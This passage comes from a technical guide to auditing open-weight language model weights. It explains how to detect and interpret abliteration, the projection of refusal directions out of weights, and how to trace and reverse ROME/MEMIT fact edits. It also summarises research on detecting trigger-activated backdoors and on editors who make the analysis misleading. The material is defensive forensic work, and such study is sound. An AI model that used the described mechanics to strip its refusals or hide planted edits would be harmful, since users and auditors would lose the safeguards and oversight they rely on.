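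In the half-removal example, u = (0.6, 0.8), uᵀW = (2, 3) and uᵀΔW = (−1, −1.5), so α = 0.5. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs, two unrelated rows would typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so a chance match is practically impossible. Rounding hardly affects the result because each entry of uᵀΔW combines thousands of weights, and most of their rounding errors cancel. Even with random quantisation errors of 6%, the cosine should stay between −0.99 and −1.

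A negative α means the edit strengthened the direction instead of shrinking it. Rank-one energy is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

This test can't completely rule out training. A LoRA trained to stop a matrix from writing along r would tend towards the same answer as the formula, because −rᵀW is the row that cancels the output exactly. Training could easily produce a cosine of −0.5, but a cosine of −0.99 in every changed matrix would be much harder to get, especially if α were the same throughout or varied smoothly with depth.

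Hurtado also used a related measure of how much of the original's component along a given direction the candidate has lost. For the direction r of a projection, that loss is α. Hurtado applied the measure to refusal directions estimated from the original's activations. On model families left out of the calibration, its balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless models it cleared) was 0.82, about the same as the 0.81 for rank-one energy. But it only tests whether a model has lost a known refusal direction. For an auditor who doesn't know what was removed, it is more useful to test whether the whole change has the form of a projection.

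The auditor can also compare the changed matrices with one another by placing their weight differences side by side as one wide matrix and computing its rank-one energy. For 12 matrices changed by equal amounts, the result is 1 if they all changed along the same direction, and 1/12, or about 0.08, if each changed along a direction perpendicular to the others. A rank-one fact edit usually affects a single matrix, so there are no other changed matrices to compare it with.

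Training can also cause some agreement. All writer matrices add to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers receive similar error signals, which push their outputs in similar directions. An auditor should therefore run the same comparison on a few known LoRA merges of the same model to see how much agreement is normal.

Projected-out directions can differ between layers, because some tools choose a separate direction for each layer. The attention output and the MLP down-projection within a layer should still share a direction. Mixture-of-experts models have more matrices to compare within a layer. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same direction for every expert matrix when they edited one such model, GPT-OSS-20B.

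*Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about removing guardrails, tested detection on 44 public checkpoints, of which 23 were abliterated and 21 were controls. A cross-matrix score separated all the abliterated models from the controls. Rank-one energy alone found 17 of the 23 with no false alarms. However, 21 controls are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 10%.

### Rescaled rows and several directions

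Some directional edits don't follow the simple formula. The table lists what the auditor can expect from the common variants and, for comparison, from two kinds of training. These expectations apply when the auditor has the right original and neither checkpoint is quantised.

| Change to the matrices | Rank-one energy | Direction across matrices | Match with the original's own component | Vanishing singular value |
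|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, fully removed | Near 1 | Same | Yes | Usually |
| One direction, partly removed | Near 1 | Same | Yes | No |
| One direction removed, rows rescaled | Can be low | Same after correction | Yes, after correction | Only for full removal |
| Several directions removed | Lower, often still high | Same subspace | Yes, if all have the same α | One per direction, for full removal |
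| Rank-one LoRA | Near 1 | May differ | Unlikely | No |
| Full fine-tuning on varied data | Low | Weak agreement | No | No |

Row rescaling multiplies each row of the edited matrix by its own factor. ΔW then includes the changes in row length as well as the projection, and these changes involve every direction the matrix can write. In the small example, restoring both rows of the fully edited matrix to their original lengths lowers the rank-one energy from 1 to 0.72.

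Restoring the row lengths matters much less in a large matrix. When d is 4,096, removing a typical direction changes a row's length by only about 0.02%, so undoing that change is barely noticeable. But if rescaling leaves the rows 5% longer or shorter on average, the energy falls to about 0.09, and the top singular vector may no longer be r.

The auditor can correct for rescaled rows. Because the projection removes so little from each row, the candidate's row is almost a multiple of the original's. Regressing the candidate's row on the original's estimates the scaling factor, and dividing the candidate's row by that factor before subtracting should restore the rank-one difference. The estimate is worse for rows where r has an unusually large entry, because the projection removes more from them. Multiplying rows by nonzero factors doesn't change a matrix's rank, so rescaling can't restore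 a singular value that full removal has reduced to zero.

Rescaling is also why the energy and the match with the original need to be considered together. If someone multiplies a whole matrix by 1.01, then ΔW = 0.01 W, and uᵀΔW is proportional to uᵀW for every direction u. This edit passes the match test perfectly, but its energy is low because no single direction dominates.

Removing k directions leaves a difference of rank k. If the original matrix writes equally strongly and independently along each direction, the rank-one energy is 1/k, which is 0.5 for two directions and 0.33 for three. It is higher if one direction dominates. The left singular vectors still span the removed directions, but each vector may be a mixture of them, and the mixture can vary from matrix to matrix. The auditor therefore has to compare the spaces spanned by the top k vectors rather than individual vectors.

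Hurtado classifies Heretic's edits as removing several directions, and found that rank-one energy still detected them. Hurtado also describes Heretic as working layer by layer. If it removes a different direction from each layer, the model loses several directions but each matrix still has a rank-one difference, which would explain the detection. An edit that removed several directions from the same matrix would be a harder test. The four checkpoints that Hurtado's combined audit missed were ordinary abliteration variants, so unusual recipes weren't the main source of its errors.

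### Learning what the direction does

An auditor who has established that someone projected out r still doesn't know why. Hurtado removed a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction from a model, and the energy was 1.0 even though the model still refused. The energy was also 1.0 for a model that someone had abliterated and then retrained to refuse, although the earlier abliteration may account for part of that score.

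*Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, presents WeightWatch, a method for finding out what such directions do. For each writer matrix, WeightWatch takes the 20 left singular vectors of ΔW with the largest singular values. It then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and measures the cosine between each of these directions and the activations at every token. The lowest and highest cosines seen so far define the normal range for each direction. WeightWatch flags a new input if its cosine with any direction falls outside that direction's range.

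The false positive rate falls as the method processes more text. A new ordinary sample has a chance of 2/n of being the highest or lowest of n samples along a given direction, so with t directions the chance of a false positive is at most about 2t/n. In a 32-layer model, the method monitors 1,160 directions across the first 29 layers, so the bound is 4.6% after 50,000 samples. The measured rates for backdoored models were below 1%.

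Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models with planted backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts with the trigger, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. They suspected that the ninth set-up's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations, but using rarer words raised the figure only to 70%.

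The method was also tested on three models trained to forget a subject or to block harmful content. It flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget those books and 95% of responses on the blocked content from a second model, but only 36% for a third, trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. So the top directions of a weight difference don't always capture what the training changed, even with the right reference.

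In the experiment most useful to an auditor, Zhong and Raghunathan had no prior suspicion to test. They ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models and, for each direction, collected the ten with the highest cosine and the ten with the lowest. Another language model then summarised what each set had in common. The summaries mentioned refusal for about 5% of the directions in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and emoji for 26 directions in Qwen and one or two in each of the others. Tests of the models' behaviour supported the emoji finding. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

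Directions can also be missing for subjects that were in the training data. OLMo had no direction whose summary mentioned politics, although political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of its fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour. The method can describe only behaviour that occurs in the conversations it processes, so an auditor who suspects a change to refusals has to include requests that the original model would refuse.

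Watching the fine-tuned model's activations makes sense for these models because they were all trained, and training usually adds something. A projection removes a direction, so the candidate's activations along r may be close to zero whatever the input. The auditor should therefore run the original model and look for the text where its activations along r are most extreme. Both ends of the range matter because SVD doesn't determine the sign of r. If the same r recurs in every changed matrix, the auditor has only one direction to interpret.

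Bulut's method interprets directions without running any text through the model. To choose its next token, a language model takes the dot product of its final vector with a stored vector for every token. Bulut's script does the same with the top singular vectors of ΔW and lists the tokens that match best. A second table shows which tokens the change to the last layer's MLP makes more likely. Another language model then uses this summary to judge whether the fine-tuning did anything suspicious.

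The backdoor in the main test made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong host. The reader flagged 40 of 47 models with this backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. The singular vectors account for only part of this success, since they showed both the old and the new ending of the host name in just 10 of 17 development models. The method flagged none of the 48 LoRA adapters that had the backdoor.

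Nobody has shown that a vocabulary list can explain a projection. A direction that matters in the middle layers may not correspond to particular words, because later layers still have to process it. Running the model is probably better if the auditor has the compute. When Bulut gave the same reader a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. For a suspected projection, the auditor could choose the prompts where the original's activations along r are most extreme and compare the two models' answers to them.

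## Recognising and reversing an edited fact

If the tensor map shows changes only in one MLP down-projection or a few neighbouring ones, the auditor should suspect a fact edit. Unlike a projection edit, a fact edit adds an output that should appear only when the model reads about a particular subject.

### How ROME and MEMIT store a fact

ROME treats an MLP's down-projection W as a memory that maps keys to values. When the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the earlier part of the MLP produces a key vector k at the last token of the subject. W maps this key to the value Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream and which helps later layers produce "Paris".

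To make the model answer "Rome", ROME finds a value v* that leads to the new answer, then changes W so that the same key produces v*. Many changes would do this, and ROME chooses the one that disturbs other keys least. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, give the formula:

ΔW = (v* − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The column v* − Wk is the new value minus the old one. C is the sum of qqᵀ over the keys q that the model produces on ordinary text, usually Wikipedia, so it measures how much that text uses each input direction. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives more weight to directions that ordinary text rarely uses. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that ΔWk equals v* − Wk.

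For example, let k = (2, 1) and v* − Wk = (1, 3), and let C have rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Then kᵀC⁻¹ = (0.5, 1) and the denominator is 2, so ΔW has rows (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 1.5). Multiplying ΔW by k gives (1, 3), which equals v* − Wk. Multiplying it by the key (2, −1) gives zero, so the edit doesn't change the output for that key.

MEMIT stores N facts at once with a similar formula:

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

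The columns of K are the N keys, and the columns of R are the changes that the edit should make to their values. The rank of ΔW is therefore at most N, and normally exactly N. MEMIT also spreads the edit across several neighbouring layers, such as layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B. One edited fact leaves a rank-one difference in the edited matrix of each layer, and 1,000 facts leave a rank-1,000 difference. The auditor can therefore find how many facts someone edited in one batch by counting only the singular values of ΔW that clearly exceed the rounding noise.

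### What the weight difference reveals

A single fact edit is large enough to measure easily. *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) reports that one ROME edit raised the norm of the edited matrix in Llama 2 7B from 117.05 to 117.12. If the update was perpendicular to the old weights, its norm was √(117.12² − 117.05²), or about 4, which is 3.5% of the matrix's norm. Removing an average direction from a matrix of that size would change it about half as much. After rounding to bfloat16, the update's rank-one energy would still be about 0.998.

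A projection also has a rank-one energy near 1, but it usually changes many matrices, whereas ROME usually changes one. A MEMIT edit of a single fact is harder to distinguish from a projection, because its edits to different layers all promote the same new answer and may share an output direction, as edits to abliterated matrices often do. The auditor can then test whether the right factor of ΔW matches the original weights, as it does in a projection. In a fact edit, the right factor is proportional to kᵀC⁻¹, which depends on the subject's key and need not match the original weights.

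The right factor can also help the auditor identify the edited subject. Multiplying ΔW by C cancels C⁻¹ and leaves rows proportional to kᵀ. In the small example, ΔW·C has rows (1, 0.5) and (3, 1.5), both multiples of the key (2, 1). With N edits, the top N right singular vectors of ΔW·C span the space containing all N keys. Sun and colleagues then run the original model on a list of candidate subjects, each in the same generic sentence, and measure how much of each subject's key lies in that space. This works even if the auditor doesn't know the edit's wording, because the key depends mostly on the subject.

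The method recovered 93% to 100% of the edited subjects in GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits. It worked equally well on MEMIT and on AlphaEdit, a 2025 editing method that keeps its updates out of the input directions that preserved knowledge relies on. The auditor doesn't need the editor's own C, since for MEMIT an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well as one from 100,000. But the list of candidates must include the right subject, and in these tests it always did.

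Once the auditor has a subject, they can look for the prompt whose answer changed. An edited model is usually very sure of its new answer, so Sun and colleagues compare the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the original and edited models' next-token probabilities on many candidate prompts. They score each prompt by the drop in entropy from the original to the edited model, divided by the edited model's entropy. After 100 MEMIT edits, the correct prompt ranked first for about half of the facts from CounterFact, a standard benchmark of false statements for testing edits, and in the top 20 for at least 94%. On ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, it ranked first for only 8% to 33%. Some misses were close. For the band Anaal Nathrakh, prompts such as "was developed in" ranked above the correct one, "was created in".

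Sun and colleagues present this mainly as a privacy risk, because people also use fact edits to delete personal data, and the weight difference can expose what they deleted. They suggest auditors could use the same analysis to check that an update does only what its publisher claims. They also show that an editor who expects the analysis can make its results misleading, so failing to find a plausible subject doesn't show that a checkpoint is unedited.

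### Tracing an edit from the edited weights

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to recover the same information without subtracting the original weights. Their main tests use single ROME edits to GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with facts from CounterFact and from a second dataset they built from the YAGO knowledge base.

The average cosine between the rows of each MLP matrix can reveal which layer was edited. All rows of a rank-one update are multiples of one row, so they point in either the same direction or the opposite one. In the GPT models, more than 80% point the same way, so adding the update makes the rows of the edited matrix more alike. For instance, adding (1, 1) to the perpendicular rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. In GPT2-XL, the average cosine rose from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending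 on the type of fact, which made the edited matrix easy to distinguish from those in other layers. The test fails on Llama 3, where about half the rows of the update point each way and their effects cancel.

A second classifier predicts the relation, meaning the type of fact, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters. Youssef and colleagues compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained the classifier on 50 edits per relation. With two possible relations, it was right 92% to 99% of the time. With 30 relations, its accuracy was 65% for GPT2-XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for a random baseline. It is most useful to an auditor who already suspects that the edit changed one of a few kinds of fact.

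Their third method, EditScope, recovers the new answer itself. It gives the model five meaningless tokens instead of a question and inserts an edited matrix in its usual place. It then trains the other weights in that layer on 600 edited matrices with known answers, until the model outputs the answer each edit was meant to produce. The trained model can then output the answer for a new edited matrix.

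For ROME edits of relations that appeared in the training data, EditScope's accuracy was 99% on GPT2-XL, 98% on GPT-J, 96% on Llama 3 and 91% on Qwen2.5. For 11 relations outside that data, accuracy was between 87% and 99.7%, with a low of 85% for a ROME variant on Qwen2.5. Accuracy was over 99% for MEND, but for MEMIT it ranged from 91% on Qwen2.5 to 66% on Mistral 7B. For AlphaEdit it was only 2% to 3%. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's weaker emphasis on the new answer, since EditScope seems to depend on edits that make their answers unusually prominent.

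To get these results, the auditor has to know which matrix changed and which method the editor used, and then make 600 similar edits for training. In the experiments, those edits started from the same unedited model, but an auditor who has that model can subtract its weights from the edited ones instead. Making the training edits on a close relative of the original might work, but Youssef and colleagues don't report trying it.

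### Restoring the original answer

An auditor who has the authentic original weights can reverse a fact edit exactly by copying the old matrix back. An auditor without them can use Youssef and colleagues' bottom-rank approximation, which is the edited matrix with its k largest rank-one parts removed. Computing it requires no training and no information about the edited fact.

The method works if the edit is concentrated in the largest parts of the edited matrix, and Li and Chu's figures suggest why it might be. Their single ROME edit has one singular value of about 4, while the original matrix's 4,096 singular values have a root mean square of 117.05/64, or 1.8, so the edit would rank among the larger parts. In GPT2-XL, the largest part of the edited matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20 for the largest part and 0.37 for the second,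 so the edit was spread over several parts.

The table shows the best results for single edits. A restoration counts as correct if the model's next token matches the original model's.

| Editing method | Model | Original answer restored | Parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 94.5% | 11 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 80.0% | 14 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 15 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 10 |
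| MEND | GPT2-XL | 74.4% | 1 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 71.0% | 1 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 54 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.9% | 33 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 64% | 2,162 |

Youssef and colleagues chose how many parts to remove by looking at the results, which an auditor without the original couldn't do. This hardly matters for ROME, since removing 15 parts gave nearly the best result on all four models. For AlphaEdit, the best number varies widely, and on Llama 3 the best result came from removing more than half of the 4,096 parts.

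Removing the false answer is easier than restoring the true one. With 15 parts removed, Llama 3 gave the edited answer 6% of the time and the original answer 80% of the time. Some of the remaining answers were close to the original, such as "footballer" instead of "soccer player" for David Beckham. Others were still wrong, and Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series after the reversal.

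The largest parts also contain much of what the model needs for other tasks. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt MLP matrices in Llama 3 from only the largest parts, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values, and the model retained 63% of its performance on language tests. Youssef and colleagues found no loss on similar tests after removing 15 parts from one matrix. They didn't run those tests for AlphaEdit, where removing thousands of parts from five matrices could do far more damage.

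The same procedure can reveal that someone edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 parts of the matrix and had the model continue 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages each time. Edited GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. This test gives some signal on Llama 3, unlike the row test, but the averages alone aren't enough to calculate a false positive rate.

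Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. They used 3,000 edits to train a single mask that sets selected weights in the edited matrix to zero, then applied it to edits it hadn't been trained on. With 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights zeroed, the model again preferred the original answer for 68% to 82% of those edits.

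Holmov and colleagues also traced what each layer contributes to the answer. In edited models, attention in later layers responded much more strongly to the edited signal, while the later MLPs behaved much as before. The mask removed the extra attention. Keeping the mask active during editing cut ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%, which suggests that edits depend on this mechanism. However, the training and test facts came from the same ten relations, so the mask might work less well on other kinds of fact. An auditor would also have to train a new mask for each model. Holmov and colleagues left AlphaEdit to future work.

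Auditors and users sometimes want to reverse only certain edits, because a publisher may have used the same method to update outdated facts. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. The technique starts from a list of facts that a detector has already flagged, then shrinks selected entries of the largest singular vectors until the model's answers to questions about those facts match the answers of a bottom-rank approximation.

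Each model received 100 edits, 50 of which were then targeted for reversal. For ROME edits of CounterFact facts in GPT2-XL, 96% of the targeted answers matched the original model's, and 74% of the other 50 edits survived. The corresponding figures for Llama 3 were 76% and 84% with ROME, but only 59% and 55% with MEMIT, and 50% and 57% with AlphaEdit. A simpler approach, which used AlphaEdit to edit the flagged facts back, usually preserved more of the other edits on CounterFact and fewer on ZsRE. Neither approach can cleanly separate unwanted MEMIT or AlphaEdit edits from wanted ones on Llama 3.

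### Classifying a single answer

A user may only want to know whether one particular answer comes from an edit. To detect this, *Has this Fact been Edited?*, an earlier paper by Youssef and colleagues, trains an AdaBoost classifier, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Its inputs are the last-layer vector at the end of the question and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The classifier trains on just 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

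The table shows its F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged answers that are edited) and recall (the share of edited answers that it flags). The last row is a control that uses the unedited model.

| Editing method | GPT-J, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, ZsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
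| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| None | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

ROME and MEMIT edits are easier to detect because they raise the probability of edited answers and mostly leave other answers unchanged. MEND also raises the probability of unedited answers, and MALMEN changes probabilities only slightly. Adding the last-layer vector to the probabilities doesn't always help. For MEND on GPT2-XL and CounterFact, detection scored 73.0 with the probabilities alone and 53.6 with both.

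The classifier can work on a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on. After training on edits to GPT2-XL, it scored 95 on ROME edits of ZsRE facts in an instruction-tuned version, almost the same as on GPT2-XL itself. An auditor can therefore make the training edits on a public base model. When the training and test facts also came from different datasets, the scores were 83 to 91 for ROME and 70 to 77 for MEMIT. For MALMEN, training on ZsRE and testing on CounterFact reduced the score to 26 on GPT-J and 7 on GPT2-XL.

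Even the ROME scores are too low for searching through large numbers of facts. On GPT-J and CounterFact, precision was 91.2% and recall was 90.2%, which implies a false positive rate of about 9% if half of the test facts were edited. If an auditor checked 10,000 facts, ten of them edited, the classifier would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about 870. It is better suited to checking a few answers that already look suspicious.

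The classifier might also do worse on newer models. Holmov and colleagues measured the average probability of the original answers before editing with ROME and of the new answers afterwards. These averages were 0.045 and 0.87 in GPT-2 XL, but only 0.000025 and 0.0002 in Llama 3.2 3B, where the difference was small compared with the variation between facts. *Has this Fact been Edited?* tested only the two GPT models. It also trained a separate classifier for each editing method, so its results don't show whether a classifier trained on ROME would detect AlphaEdit.

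### Side effects and long sequences of edits

A fact edit can also disturb answers that the editor didn't intend to change. On GPT-2 XL, Holmov and colleagues found that single ROME edits raised the average perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and some raised it above a million. Such damage would be obvious to anyone who ran the model. But ROME raised Llama 3.2's perplexity only from 9.46 to 9.59, and 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits barely affected GPT-2 XL, so normal perplexity is weak evidence that a model is unedited.

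How easily an edit can be detected may also depend on which fact was changed. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) studied models whose knowledge they controlled and found that side effects may be widespread when the edited subject has relationships with many objects or is firmly embedded in the model. Facts with similar relations were also more likely to change. An auditor who suspects an edit about a famous person could therefore look for errors in related facts, but an edit about an obscure subject might cause few such errors.

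Repeated edits leave a much clearer trace because the edited matrices grow. In Li and Chu's test on Llama 2 7B, the norm of a matrix edited with MEMIT rose from 116.6 to 121.7 after 100 edits, then to 6,307 after 500 and 9,291 after 1,000. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) compared the edited layers of Llama 3 8B with the rest of the model after up to 10,000 edits. With MEMIT, the norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original size, and with AlphaEdit they doubled. The layers before and after the edited ones didn't change. An auditor could notice such a jump even without the original model by plotting the norms of all the down-projections in layer order.

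Norm growth alone doesn't prove that someone edited facts. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that full fine-tuning, LoRA and continued pretraining also increase the norms of the matrices they update. A large increase confined to a few neighbouring layers is stronger evidence of editing. The study also found that activation norms after the edited layers fall as the matrix norms rise, so an auditor who can run the model can check activation norms too.

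By the time the drift is obvious, the model may hardly work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. Performance on general tests and the success of the edits held up at first, fell quickly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Meanwhile, the matrices' main singular vectors rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the originals. Someone who wants to distribute a usable model is therefore more likely to make a few edits, which leave little drift, or to use a newer method that avoids the collapse.

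REVIVE, Zhang and colleagues' method, takes the update from an existing editor and removes every component that involves the original matrix's largest singular directions. With REVIVE, MEMIT edits to Llama 3 still had a success rate of 83% on ZsRE after 10,000 edits. Bottom-rank reversal looks for edits in the matrix's largest singular components, so it may work poorly on these edits, though nobody seems to have tested this. Subtracting the original matrix from the edited one should still work, because removing components from an update can't increase its rank, so a single fact edited with ROME and REVIVE would still leave a rank-one difference in one matrix.

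## Examining weights when no original is available

Without an original to subtract, the auditor has to search the candidate's matrices for features that training rarely produces. Full directional projection is the most promising case because the auditor can search directly for the missing direction.

### A missing direction in one matrix

A matrix that can't write along some direction r has a singular value of zero. To judge whether a zero is suspicious, the auditor needs to know how small the other singular values normally get, which depends on the matrix's shape.

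A large matrix of independent random entries provides a baseline. If it has n rows and m columns, with n no larger than m, and is scaled so that a typical row has length 1, its singular values lie between 1 − √c and 1 + √c, where c = n/m. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) cites this standard result. With four times as many columns as rows, c is 1/4 and the range is 0.5 to 1.5.

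The MLP down-projections in GPT-J, the model behind PoisonGPT, have this shape, with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns. If r were fully removed and the weights then rounded to bfloat16, the output along r would be about 0.0017 instead of exactly zero. That is about 300 times smaller than the lower edge of 0.5, so the removal would be obvious in a random matrix.

Attention output matrices are usually square, so c is 1 and the range is 0 to 2. Very small singular values therefore occur naturally. A random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would have about four singular values below 0.0017, so one more near zero wouldn't stand out.

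Partial removal is harder to detect, even in the wider matrix. If someone halves the output along r, the predicted smallest singular value is about 0.41, only slightly below the edge.

Quantisation can turn a full removal into a partial one. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) describes an abliterated model whose maker measured how much of the projection survived in the stored weights. The removal was 92% to 100% complete in most of the edited matrices but only 52% complete in 28 others, where 4-bit storage had rounded much of the edit away. An auditor who searched only for exact zeros would miss those 28 matrices.

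### Pooling the writer matrices

A direction removed from the whole model should be missing from many matrices at once, so the auditor can test them together. The first step is to scale the writer matrices W₁, W₂, … so that their entries have the same typical size. The auditor then looks for the unit vector r that minimises the total squared output along r:

‖rᵀW₁‖² + ‖rᵀW₂‖² + … = rᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ + W₂W₂ᵀ + …)r

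The minimum is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets, and r is its eigenvector. Placing all the matrices side by side and taking the smallest singular value gives the same answer. For a model with 4,096 residual-stream dimensions, the matrix in brackets is 4,096 by 4,096, so an ordinary computer could do the calculation in minutes.

Pooling matrices by placing them side by side removes zero singular values that have unrelated causes. A matrix with rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6) can't produce output along (0.6, 0.8), and one with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) can't produce output along (0.89, −0.45). Each has a singular value of zero, but the pooled matrix's smallest singular value is 1.4 because no output direction is missing from both.

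The pooled matrix is also much wider, which narrows the normal range. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with an attention output matrix of 4,096 columns and a down-projection matrix of 14,336. Pooling them gives 589,824 columns, 144 times the number of rows. If the weights were random, c would be 1/144 and the singular values would lie between 0.92 and 1.08. Halving the output along one direction in every matrix would lower the smallest value to about 0.50, far below that range.

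Many edits change only some layers, so the auditor should also pool neighbouring layers in small groups. Even a single layer's two writer matrices have 4.5 times as many columns as rows, which gives a lower edge of 0.53. Checking each layer separately covers tools that remove a different direction from each one.

The square matrices become useful again once the auditor has a suspected direction r. If r was chosen without looking at a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W, ‖rᵀW‖ is within a few per cent of 1. An auditor can therefore find r in the down-projections and then measure ‖rᵀW‖ for each attention output matrix. A value near zero would be very hard to explain by chance, and the matrices with low values would identify the edited layers.

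The pooled check follows from the algebra of projection, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on real checkpoints. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* also examines a suitable test case, a version of a Qwen model in which all 144 matrices that write to the residual stream come from an abliterated release. According to the uploader, one direction is missing from every layer. The first abliterated model in that study would need a variant of the check, because its maker removed the direction from matrices that read the residual stream, such as the query and key projections. The auditor would have to pool those matrices and look for an input direction that they all map to zero.

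### Directions that were never used

A missing direction can have innocent causes. Training may never have led the model to write along it, or the developer may have pruned it. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, counted matrix rows in which at least 80% of the weights were smaller than 0.01. Such rows made up about 37.5% of the rows in Gemma 2 2B but only 0.34% in Llama 3.2 3B. Phi-2 had 959 rows in which at least 80% of the weights were below one millionth. These counts aren't limited to writer matrices, but they show that nearly empty rows are common in some models and rare in others. If the same row is nearly empty in every writer matrix, the pooled check will find a missing direction that is easy to recognise because it lies along a single coordinate.

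Some interpretability tools also remove a direction from the weights when they load a model, without changing its output. GPT-2, GPT-J and other models with standard LayerNorm subtract the average of the residual vector's entries before each layer reads it, so removing the direction with equal entries from every writer matrix has no effect on the output. The auditor can rule this out by checking whether all the entries of r are about equal.

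For less obvious directions, the matrices that read the residual stream may help. If no layer ever wrote along r during training, these matrices should respond to it only weakly. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) note in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that, in small game-playing networks, an input that was never active gets no training signal, so its weights stay small. If someone removed r after training, the reading matrices should still respond to it at full strength. An auditor who finds that these matrices respond strongly to a direction no layer writes along therefore has better evidence of an edit than the missing direction alone. This comparison is untested too, and it could fail where the token embeddings write along r.

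### When an added fact disappears among the weights

A fact edit adds a rank-one matrix instead of removing a direction, so the auditor would look for an unusually large singular value. Results from random matrix theory suggest that this search would miss an edit that is too weak. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, showed that a hidden direction in random data affects the largest eigenvalue only if it is strong enough. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi extended this kind of result to rank-one additions to rectangular matrices.

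In the units used above, suppose someone adds a rank-one matrix of strength θ, meaning that its only nonzero singular value is θ. If θ is at most c^(1/4), the largest singular value stays at the normal upper edge, 1 + √c. If θ is larger, one singular value moves out to

√((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ

For GPT-J's shape, the threshold is (1/4)^(1/4), or about 0.71. An addition of strength 0.7 leaves the largest singular value at 1.5, the same as with no addition, while one of strength 1 raises it to 1.58.

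Even above the threshold, the outlying part only approximates the addition. At strength 1, the squared cosine between the top left singular vector and the added output direction is 0.60, and the corresponding value on the input side is 0.375. At strength 2, these rise to 0.93 and 0.79. Below the threshold, both tend to zero, so the top singular vectors contain no usable information about the edit.

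In a matrix with 4,096 rows, a strength of 0.71 corresponds to about 1.1% of the matrix's norm. The single ROME edit that Li and Chu measured in Llama 2 was about 3.5% of the norm, or a strength of 2.2. In a random matrix of GPT-J's shape, an edit that strong would produce a singular value of 2.5, well above the edge of 1.5.

The formula assumes that the added matrix is unrelated to the weights, so it doesn't apply to a projection, whose right factor comes from the weights. It also covers only what the auditor can learn from the singular values and vectors. An auditor who already suspected an edit's output direction u and input direction v could calculate uᵀWv directly. In a random matrix with 16,384 columns, this number would typically be about 0.008 without an edit, so even an addition of strength 0.7 would be easy to see. But the auditor would usually have to guess both directions, and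 real facts stored in the matrix could also give high values.

### Why trained weights differ from random ones

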